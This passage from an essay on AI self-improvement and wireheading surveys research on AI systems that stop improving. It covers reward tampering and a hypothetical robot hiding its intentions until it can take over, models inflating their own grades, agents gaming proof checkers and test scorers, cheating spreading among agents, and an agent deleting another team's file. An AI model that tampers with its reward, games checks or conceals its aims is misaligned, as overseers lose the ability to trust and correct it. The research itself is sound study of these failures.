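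Cohen and Hutter argued that the agent would never finish this work, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans. For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 every day until something shuts it down, and the risk of that is 1 in 1,000 per day. It can expect 1,000 days of reward. If it reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000, it can expect 10,000 days. However safe it already is, another tenfold reduction in risk multiplies its expected reward by ten.

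Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare such a machine to a bear that people trained as a cub by giving it fish. The adult bear discovers that it can simply take the fish. A mining robot that took control of its reward would also need electricity and spare parts, and it would need people not to switch it off. It might therefore hide its intentions and keep delivering ore until it was strong enough to take over, so its owners might see no sign of trouble beforehand. Bengio and colleagues list self-improvement among the subgoals that would help with almost any goal, and it would help the robot protect its reward too. If they are right, wireheading could make an AI useless to its owners without slowing its growth in ability.

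Eubanks's robot and the one in these warnings differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Suppose the machine with daily rewards valued each day's reward at only 90% of the previous day's. Reducing the risk of shutdown from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then raise the total value of its future from 9.91 to 9.99, a gain of less than 1%. Such a machine would have little reason to defend itself, let alone to design a better version of itself to do so. Damage was one of the inputs to 0x2A's reward, so if the robot has overwritten all the inputs, it no longer gets any signal to repair itself. It will sit still and break down if it only reacts to its signals, but it will foresee the breakdown if it plans ahead.

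Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness, which they call myopia, as a possible way to make advanced agents safe, though they have concerns about it. But a short-sighted robot is less likely to reach Eubanks's frontier, because the benefits of redesigning itself come much later. To collapse as he described, 0x2A has to look far enough ahead to make itself brilliant, then either stop looking ahead or damage its ability to plan when it tampers with its reward.

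### Whether trained systems want reward at all

Both sides of this dispute assume that the machine wants its reward. The introduction to Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* mentions an objection to this assumption. In training, the reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the system, so that actions which led to high numbers become more likely. The system receives nothing it could enjoy. Training therefore produces a system that behaves in ways that earned high reward, and many different motives could produce that behaviour.

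The agent in Thorstad's example gathered keys and ignored the chests it was supposed to open. It had learned to want something other than what its trainers intended. A mining robot might likewise come to want ore, full containers, or digging itself. None of those motives gives it a reason to overwrite its reward, because it would expect to dig less afterwards, which it would count as a loss.

One could reply by pointing to the system's intelligence. Bengio and colleagues argue that a machine which understands its own training will notice that every past success coincided with a high value appearing in a certain place in the computer's memory. They call tampering the uniquely correct way for it to generalise. That is true of a machine trying to predict and maximise its reward, but a machine that already wants ore can learn the same facts about its memory and have no reason to tamper with it.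 Since wanting ore and wanting reward lead to the same behaviour during training, we can't tell from good training results which of the two a system has learned.

Eubanks imagined software that lets you adjust your own mind with sliders, so that you could feel happy with your weight instead of losing any. He accepted that not everyone would use it. He thought an "overriding caution against self-change" might protect a machine too, but would also rule out any rapid improvement. Ruling out all rapid improvement seems too strong a conclusion, because a robot can refuse to touch its reward signal and still design itself a better drill. Changes to its own reasoning are harder to judge, because it may be unable to predict how they will affect its motives.

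### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested a simple version of 0x2A's situation with two small language models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained the models to do three tasks and then grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, one model soon gave its one-sentence summaries about 0.95 out of 1, while their actual score was about 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, the actual score reached about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grade had no effect on the reward, it remained overconfident about its summaries, but by much less. The other model solved 75% of its arithmetic problems and still inflated its grades.

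Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, came closer to Eubanks's story, because their model improved a great deal before it collapsed. It answered each mathematics problem 32 times and was rewarded for every answer that matched its most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, since the most common answer is often right. Accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. But on the hardest of the three training sets, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. The reward suddenly jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned a nearly perfect reward because its answers always matched.

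This collapse also ended the learning. In the method Shafayat and colleagues used, the model learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the average for that problem. If all 32 answers agree, every reward is 1, so the average is also 1 and the difference is zero. The only training signal left from that problem is a weak penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour. In that sense the model stopped improving, as 0x2A did, but it had no insight into its own design. Small adjustments during training pushed it towards agreeing with itself because that was easier than being right. Eubanks expected this failure only in machines smart enough to understand themselves, but it occurred in a model far weaker than a human mathematician.

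Shafayat and colleagues could preserve the peak performance by checking a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training in time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation (2026)*, a model that judged its own solutions learned to get wrong ones approved, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Supplying the true answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. Such checks are easy in mathematics, where somebody knows the answers, but harder for open research questions, including how to build a better AI.

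### Cheating in groups of agents

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a better match for a robot that rewrites its own programs. It started with a single coding agent that could edit its own software, but not the language model it ran on. The system tested each new version and kept those that could still edit software in an archive, from which it chose the parents of later versions. After 80 rounds, the success rate on one set of programming tasks had risen from 20% to 50%.

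In a separate run, the researchers asked it to fix a fault in which the language model falsely reported using a tool. Their scoring program looked for markers that recorded tool use. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the program could no longer detect the fault. This is close to what 0x2A did. That branch had improved only its score, though another made real progress on the fault. The archive works much like Eubanks's exception for populations, because every version in it keeps some chance of having descendants, and one bad branch doesn't end the search. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing which versions became parents.

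In a 2026 experiment that ended worse, Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the trick spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes no problems were left. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) adds that the fake proofs proved none of the conjectures, and that one agent sent the organisers a technical report with a fix, which they read only afterwards.

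Only 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter of them audited the proofs, boycotted the contest or filed complaints. Most of the agents still had the goal of proving theorems, but once the checker counted every conjecture as solved, they had nothing left to work on. Eubanks described this danger of a shared signal for civilisations, and it shows why ten lines of AI systems may not be ten independent chances.

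Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how far such cheating spreads in experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty and could be passed only by breaking the rules. In one model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of agents who saw the rejected code still cheated.

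In Vaid's experiments, agents that had cheated once did not always keep cheating, which matters for Eubanks's conjecture. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had reached 30% on the first problem, no agent cheated on the second. Models also differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

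The security company Gray Swan also found large differences among the models it tested in late 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The average was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a low of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a high of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent did the task badly, but it was still trying to complete it and hadn't tampered with its own reward.

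GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated least in these tests, although one might expect the strongest models to cheat most if the risk of collapse rose with intelligence. Its developers have worked to prevent cheating, a safeguard that an unsupervised robot on an asteroid might lack. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The cheating rates therefore don't refute Eubanks, but they also don't support the idea that today's models are approaching a frontier where collapse becomes likely.

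Cheating can also slow AI progress by alarming the people in charge. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced development to strengthen its safeguards after agents that were cheating on a cybersecurity test caused a real breach at another company. OpenAI slowed down even though the agents were as driven as before to get a high score.

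## An order for one million paperclips: whether a finished task ends the drive to improve

Eubanks's robot stops digging because it has learned to fake its reward. An AI could also stop simply because it has finished the job. Suppose a factory owner orders exactly one million paperclips from the AI that runs the factory. This goal is bounded, meaning that the AI can meet it in full, whereas an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible always has more to do. Once the AI has boxed the millionth paperclip, it seems to have no further use for steel, electricity or a better version of itself.

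Bostrom argued that such an AI might never stop. It can't be completely certain that there are a million paperclips, since it may have miscounted, its cameras may be faulty, or some clips may not meet the specification. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers even a slightly better chance of success, which it can get by recounting the clips and replacing any that are missing. In Bostrom's example from 2012, an agent that wants only 32 paperclips would "keep testing and re-testing" and gather resources for more tests.

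*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) restates Bostrom's later version, in which the goal is a million paperclips. If the AI has to make at least a million, it can make extra ones as insurance. If it has to make exactly a million, it can keep building computing hardware to get better at judging whether it has succeeded, and so go on improving itself after the job is done. Bostrom calls this outcome "infrastructure profusion", according to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of his 2014 book.

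### What another recount is worth

Counting the paperclips again helps an AI only if it can act on a shortfall. The count itself does not make success more likely, since an AI that is 99.9% sure of having a million paperclips should expect, on average, to be 99.9% sure afterward too. Bostrom noted that information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect a decision.

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose the AI puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000. Each recount, with any repairs, cuts that chance to a tenth. The first recount raises the AI's expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. The second adds 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. What the AI does next depends on its costs and on its decision rule:

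- If recounts cost nothing, it never stops, because every recount adds something.
- If each recount costs 0.0001 of the value of success, it recounts once, for a net gain of 0.0008. A second recount would cost more than it adds, so the AI stops.
- If it accepts any chance of success of at least 99.9%, it stops at once.

Bostrom wrote that the agent continues only if doing so has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do. Most people have other things to do, so they don't spend their lives recounting paperclips. An AI with a single goal has no other use for its time or steel, but it still runs risks. If seizing a power station for more computing created a 1% chance that people would wreck the factory, the AI would be risking far more than the 0.0009 it could gain.

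Bostrom expected resources to become much easier to acquire as technology matures, so an agent could keep adding safeguards indefinitely despite steeply diminishing returns. In the example, if the resources needed for a recount fell tenfold each time, as the benefit does, every recount would be worth making. An AI that can improve itself might achieve this by designing more efficient counters. But the design work would also use resources, and after the first recount even a perfect counter could add no more than 0.0001.

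Ten recounts with the same faulty camera will also repeat the same mistake. To remove that kind of doubt, the AI needs a better camera or better judgement, and this is the most direct way an unfinished check can lead to self-improvement.

A deadline removes most of the problem. If the owner wants a million paperclips by midnight on Friday, nothing the AI does on Saturday can change whether it succeeded, so a recount then is worthless, however little effort it takes. "As soon as possible" doesn't work as well. The AI in Gallow's example has no reason to improve itself before fetching a quart of milk, but after delivering the milk it could spend centuries making sure it had done so. Even with a fixed deadline, the AI may acquire whatever resources it can before time runs out.

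### Agents that settle for good enough

The AI that stops at 99.9% is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts his view that real organisms lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they set a threshold for each thing they care about and take an option that meets them all. Reinhard Selten, another economist, added that optimising an unfamiliar problem leads to an infinite regress, because the agent would first have to find the best way to search for the answer, and before that the best way to choose a search method, and so on. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly describes AI agents as looking for an adequate plan, with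 the decision of when to stop being part of how they allocate a limited budget.

A satisficer stops only if it can reach its threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. Each action's score is the share of past trials spent on it multiplied by its payoff minus a satisfaction level. If one action's payoff exceeds that level, trying it more often raises its score, and the agent settles on it. If every action falls short, trying one more often lowers its score, so the agent keeps switching. An AI that required 99.9% certainty, but whose cameras could never get it past 99%, would likewise keep searching.

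In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, an easy way to reach its threshold is to become a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so having a maximiser in charge is at least as good by the satisficer's own measure. If rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out its own plan, the satisficer may as well do so.

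A reader supplied an example that Armstrong added to the argument. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and could expect 9, so she turns herself into a maximiser to meet her target. Other readers pointed out that if Sally could commit in advance to refusing the 9, she wouldn't need to become a maximiser.

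If Armstrong is right, a contented AI could build a successor that wants as much as it can get, and improvement would start again. Some readers objected that he had misdescribed what a satisficer wants. If 9 paperclips and 10 are equally good to the agent, it gains nothing by becoming an agent that prefers 10. Armstrong answered that this is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Such an agent doesn't want extra paperclips, but it still wants to be surer of the ones it has, which brings back the problem of endless recounts.

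A threshold on the expected number of paperclips can be met by a gamble that will almost certainly produce none. An agent that needs an expected 9 would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average comes to 10. Armstrong also considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold once it got there. He thought it would immediately blind itself or switch itself off, because an agent that learns nothing new never has to lower its expectations. That agent would certainly stop improving itself, but it would be useless to its owner.

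Armstrong returned to satisficers in 2015 and concluded that their main problem is that their behaviour is undefined. A satisficer that can meet its goal by pressing a button might press it and do nothing else. It might also rebuild itself as a maximiser that presses the button, or take over the world and then press it. All of these meet the threshold, which is all the agent's goal contains. The threshold sets no limit on effort, so a satisficer need not be lazy, as people often picture it. We therefore can't infer from the threshold alone whether the AI will improve itself, which weakens the case for a stall as much as the case for an explosion.

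### Designs meant to keep effort in proportion

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017), then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), approached the problem from the designer's side. He used the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. A broom that scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise gains nothing from filling a second one. But if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has buckets to spare, it will keep pouring in case there is a leak. Mickey's first mistake was to leave out other things he cared about, such as a dry floor. His second was to have the broom maximize its expected score, when he wanted one that would "not try too hard".

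*Mild optimization* names this missing quality and illustrates it with an AI that paints one car pink and then stops. Telling the AI to have little impact on the world isn't enough, because it might try as hard as possible to reduce its impact to zero. The hardest part is keeping the AI mild when it builds another AI or modifies itself. A satisficer may be as willing to build a maximiser as another satisficer. Even a person who wants to avoid effort might, if clever enough, build an AI to do their work, because building it would take less effort than doing the work themselves. An AI can build a powerful successor for a similar reason.

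The quantilizer, proposed by the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, addresses that last difficulty. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer starts with a distribution over possible actions, for instance those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The AI ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, or the top 1%. With the top 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the AI picked from that distribution. With the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

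Suppose human factory managers, given an order for paperclips, would respond by building a more powerful AI once in a million cases. A quantilizer choosing from the top 1% would do so at most once in 10,000 cases. This is a safeguard against Armstrong's problem, since building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. But the safeguard depends on whose behaviour the quantilizer draws on. If the distribution came from the staff of an AI company, who routinely build better AI, the limit would give no protection. The safeguard also weakens with repetition. Over 10,000 orders, the expected number of times the quantilizer builds a more powerful AI could reach one, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

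Later proposals change how hard the agent tries, or what it aims for. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests that an agent should try less hard in unfamiliar situations, where it knows less about its goal. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting counts as a miss. But a plan with an even chance of making two million paperclips or none would still meet a target of one million on average, so the designers add safety criteria for choosing among plans.

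Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects satisficers and quantilizers to lose too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. It says most such designs are untested in frontier systems, with the exception of a form of short-sighted training in which an overseer approves or rejects each step of the agent's work, and the agent gets no credit for what the step leads to later. In one experiment, this kept coding agents from writing easy tests that their later code could pass. An agent trained this way also has less reason to improve itself for the sake of later steps, unless the overseer approves of the upgrade. If developers do avoid designs like satisficers and quantilizers because they perform worse, we shouldn't expect many powerful AI systems to stall as a result of being designed to settle for a good enough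 outcome.

### Finishing the order and finishing the upgrades

An AI can stop improving long before it finishes a task, or keep improving after the task is done. How much it needs to improve to meet a bounded goal depends mainly on the size of the task.

Suppose the factory AI makes 1,000 paperclips a day and wants to fill its order as early as possible. At any point it can halt production for 100 days to double its speed. An upgrade halves the time needed for the remaining work, so it gets the order done sooner only if that work would otherwise take more than 200 days.

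| Order | Time without upgrades | Upgrades worth making | Final speed | Time with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 paperclips | 100 days | None | 1,000 a day | 100 days |
| 1 million | 1,000 days | 3 | 8,000 a day | 425 days |
| 100 million | 100,000 days | 9 | 512,000 a day | About 1,095 days |

To fill the order for one million paperclips, the AI makes all its upgrades before it makes a single paperclip, then works for 125 days without improving. Its final speed rises roughly in proportion to the size of the order, so a bounded goal leads to bounded improvement. But the bound can be very high. Curing a disease or proving a hard theorem is also a bounded task, and it might take an AI far more capable than any person. In such cases, an intelligence explosion could happen before the AI is content to stop improving.

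The AI has less reason to improve if it doesn't care when it finishes. An upgrade is then worth having only if it makes success more likely, and it can't raise the chance of success by more than the remaining chance of failure. If the AI has a 60% chance of filling the order, an upgrade could be worth up to 40% of the value of success. Once it has filled the order and is 99.9% sure that it has, an upgrade is worth at most 0.1% of that value. Upgrades that use considerable resources can therefore be worthwhile before the order is filled, but afterward only those that use almost none can be.

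This reasoning assumes the AI has one goal and follows it throughout. Soares warned that a system with a bounded goal may have parts with open-ended goals, such as a process that keeps trying to use memory more efficiently. That process could keep improving the system after the cauldron was full. He also pointed out that an AI told to suspend itself might leave a second AI running to finish the job, even though it would look from the outside as if the AI had stopped.

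Current language models give some evidence about when a system decides it is good enough. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself done. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, and in others it had to make itself happier, or better in whatever sense it chose. Each model had nine runs, normally limited to 20 rounds each.

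Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves done in every run. Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds, on the grounds that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". GPT-4o declared itself done in only one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended another of its runs, it reached 101 rounds. Grok-4 stopped when it was given no goal or told to make itself happier, but not when it was told to make itself better. The instruction made a difference for Grok-4, at least, and "better" has no natural end point, unlike a million paperclips.

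The Claude models resemble the AI that recounts once and stops, and GPT-4o resembles the one that loses nothing by recounting. But GPT-4o's persistence achieved little. It kept adding material, such as frameworks for calming a crisis, and showed no sign of noticing the diminishing returns. Stopping early doesn't show that a model lacks the motive to improve, either. Changing a prompt leaves the underlying model as it was, and there may have been little left to gain after three rounds. In Chalmers's terms, the obstacle could have been structural. A test of motive would have to offer a model an upgrade that clearly worked and see whether the model declined it.

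### When another order follows

A single order for 100,000 paperclips does not justify a 100-day upgrade that would save only 50 days. If the factory expects three such orders, the upgrade saves 150 days and is worth making. With an endless supply of orders, every doubling of speed eventually makes up for the time it took. The tenth would save less than two and a half hours per order, so it would take 1,024 orders to recover the 100 days. The AI's need for more ability therefore has no limit, even though each order is finite and the AI completes it.

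An AI has a reason to improve between orders if its goal is to keep filling them. If it cares only about the current order, the factory owner still has a reason to improve it and can order the upgrade as a separate job. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly suggests, for safety reasons, giving AI systems well-defined tasks and limited resources. People would have to spend time issuing commands, but the paper argues that little value would be lost, because work such as finding cures needs deep expertise but rarely full autonomy.

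A system might also want things that its orders don't call for. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, so that it has less reason to work against them, provided this doesn't make the AI less useful. An AI that worked only to get what it wanted might lose interest in working once it got it, whereas one that just carries out instructions would continue as before.

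Designing a better AI can itself be a bounded task. A company could order a system 10% better than the one it has, and the AI could deliver it, check it once and stop. The company could then give the same order to the new system. Forty-nine such orders would produce the hundredfold increase in Chalmers's argument, even if each system aimed only to finish its own order.

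## AI research agents that stop before their time is up

A company that asks an AI agent to build a better AI system can also tell the agent how long to work on it. In experiments with research tasks, agents often submit their work long before the time runs out, even though they could still have improved it. This is the closest anyone has come to observing a system that could make progress but doesn't. Some of the tasks involve training AI models or making them run faster, so they resemble part of the work of building a successor.

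### Two early benchmarks

OpenAI researchers noticed the problem when they tested agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a set of data (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024, *MLE-bench*). Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) per competition, and the researchers counted how often its entry would have won a medal against the human entrants.

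GPT-4o ran in three harnesses, the software that lets a model run commands and shows it the results. Two of them, MLAB and OpenHands, let the model decide when it had finished. Their runs tended to end early, sometimes within minutes, even though the prompt told the model to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, kept prompting the model for improvements until the 24 hours were up or it had produced 500 versions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. Persistence explains only part of this gap, because AIDE's developers had designed it for Kaggle competitions. Extending AIDE's runs to 100 hours raised its medal rate only to 11.8%. Agents have since become much better at these competitions. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals in 77.3% of the 22 easiest ones, with 12 hours for each.

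*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what happens when an agent can't stop. The researchers gave agents 12 hours per paper to replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch. A language model then graded the work against a detailed list of requirements, which the researchers had written with the papers' authors. Of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then tested three of the models without the option to end the task and with instructions to work in small steps.

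| Model | Score when it could end the task | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom finished early, so it had less to gain. Starace and colleagues also suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They changed the prompts and the option to stop at the same time, so the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

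Even without the option to stop, o1 gained little from extra time. When it had 36 hours instead of 12, its average score rose only to 26.0%, and on the papers where the researchers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours, most of the progress came in the first hour. People with doctoral training in machine learning started more slowly but overtook it after about a day. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

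### Early stopping in 2026

Newer models are far more capable, but many still stop early. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. An agent can submit work many times, and its best submission counts. In 66% of the runs the agent chose to stop, typically after using 32% of its time. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs itself and typically used 21% of the time, while GLM-5.2 typically used all of it. GPT-5.5 gained the fewest points for the time available, but the second most per hour worked.

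To learn what makes an agent stop, Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment. Agents tended to stop just after submitting something. Once the researchers accounted for that, neither the current score nor the time since the last improvement helped predict stopping. The final submission was often a poor reason to stop, since it set a new best score only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions.

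Runs that had a similar score when others stopped, but kept working, gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, they gained 7.2 points. This suggests that the agents that stopped could have made more progress, although the runs that continued may have been better placed to improve in ways the scores didn't show.

Telling agents how long to work has mixed results. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and requested three different durations for each task. When asked to work for the longest duration, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time, typically after less than a third of the requested time. When the requested duration was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer on average, while GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer.

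Fable responded much more to the request when a task had no natural end. In one such task, from *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent trains a small language model further to raise its test scores. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's estimates imply that asking Fable to work 16 times longer made it work about eight times longer on open-ended tasks, compared with 1.6 times longer on the others.

The extra time often didn't improve scores, which were the same for the shortest and longest requests on nearly two thirds of tasks and rose on only about a quarter. Many of the tasks were exam questions or other jobs with a definite answer, where stopping early is sensible. But Astra sometimes just filled the time. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep, and in another 74 it went back over earlier work.

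### Ways to keep an agent working

Developers have several remedies, and the simplest is a firmer instruction. The prompt in *TraceML* (2026) tells the agent "don't exit voluntarily before the timer ends" and forbids it to use any tool that would finish the task. An agent that thinks it is done should spend the remaining time on something else, such as combining several models. Reminders of the time left may also help. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent that received them did steadily better with larger time budgets. Its performance at a given hour also depended on its total time budget, which suggests that it planned for the time available.

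A stop hook is a small program that intercepts an agent's attempt to finish and tells it to continue, so the agent doesn't have to remember the instruction. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a stop hook in 150 runs in which agents tried to speed up or otherwise improve the software for training and running AI models. The paper describes three runs in which an agent had declared its work complete. After the hook sent it back, GLM 5.3 Flash raised its score by 24.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 14.0% and GPT-6 Astra by 7.3%. Hu and colleagues selected these three runs, so the gains may not be typical. Of the 150 runs, 135 improved their best score in the second half of their time, usually by a few per cent.

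An outer loop tests the agent's result when the agent stops, and launches a new attempt if the result fails or time remains. Zheng and colleagues estimated the benefit from their recorded runs by treating another attempt by the same model as the restart. Restarting whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result so far, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Restarting an agent that was still working but had made no recent progress lowered the score, because it threw away what the agent had built. Returning the last attempt's final state instead of the best result scored about 8 points lower than a single run.

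An agent that stops after every change can still contribute to a long series of improvements if an outer loop keeps restarting it. Autoloop, a tool from GitHub Next, runs an agent on a schedule. In each run, the agent proposes one change, a command measures the result, and the tool keeps the change only if the measurement improves. The tool also saves lessons for the next run.

### Autoresearch and Conitzer's trial

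In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, released a loop of this kind called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, his aim was to make the fastest research progress "indefinitely" and without human involvement. The agent works on the code that trains a small language model. It makes a change, trains the model for about five minutes, and measures the result. It keeps the change if the model has improved, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. The agent is not allowed to edit the code that measures success, which prevents one way of cheating. Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst, Janakiram MSV, named this "the Karpathy Loop" and identified its parts as one file to edit, one measurable goal and a time limit for each experiment.

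The time limit doesn't apply to the loop as a whole. A guide by Verdent quotes the agent's instruction to "NEVER STOP" once the experiment loop has begun. In an early run, the agent did 83 experiments and kept 15 improvements, according to a progress chart reproduced by Garry's List. Most of these improvements adjusted existing settings, for example by halving the amount of data in each training step or changing how fast the model learns. In a longer run, according to a personal page by rajveer43 (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in 48 hours and made training about 11% more efficient. This is real progress on a small model, but a modest gain for 700 attempts.

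Ordering agents never to stop can't prevent their gains from flattening. The average rate of improvement fell by almost nine tenths between the early and late parts of the AutoLab runs. Zheng and colleagues calculated that 28% of this slowdown came from agents quitting, and the rest from slower progress in the runs that were still going.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), AI researcher Vincent Conitzer describes an informal trial that shows how much can depend on a request. In November 2026, he used an ordinary account to ask an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did this without further help, though the resulting model was far weaker than the AI itself. Conitzer then asked it to improve the model, and it tested many changes, apparently with some success.

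The AI in this trial had done what Conitzer asked, and he hadn't told it how long to work, so it hadn't stopped early. But it began to improve the model only when he asked it to. Autoresearch builds the same request into a loop, so nobody has to repeat it.

### Habit, misjudgement or a shortage of ideas

An agent might stop early because it learned the habit in training, because it wrongly believes the work is finished, or because it has run out of ideas. Only a shortage of ideas would remain a problem after every attempt to keep the agent working.

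Chat models learn to answer a request and then wait for the next one, and this habit may carry over to long tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a run in which qwen3.7-max stopped after about 65 seconds with a hypothesis but no experiment, and wrote "Ready for your next instruction". Zheng and colleagues found that agents stop after submitting work, whatever their score, which also points to a habit. The differences between models point to one too, since they largely remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's harnesses. *1GC-7RC* (2026) found that an agent using GPT-5.5 used only half its time on average, while the other agents typically used all of theirs, and suggests that GPT-5.5 tends to limit how much text it writes. Agents may also not know how much time they have left, since they checked a clock in only 10% of the AutoLab runs.

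In 87% of the AutoLab runs that an agent ended, the agent finished by claiming that the work was complete. This suggests that agents stop because of misjudgement, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent that stops out of habit could make the same claim. One experiment recorded what the agent thought of its work, which is more informative.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had five days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for computing. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. By the deadline, both agents had submitted papers that their own reviews rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. The researchers gave them another day, but both still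 finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The agents didn't think their papers were good enough, so a mistaken belief that the work was finished can't explain why they stopped.

A shortage of good ideas explains more of what happened. After critical reviews of their methods, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. One spent nine hours of the extra day testing a new method, which failed. The human researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had similar difficulties with one of the questions.

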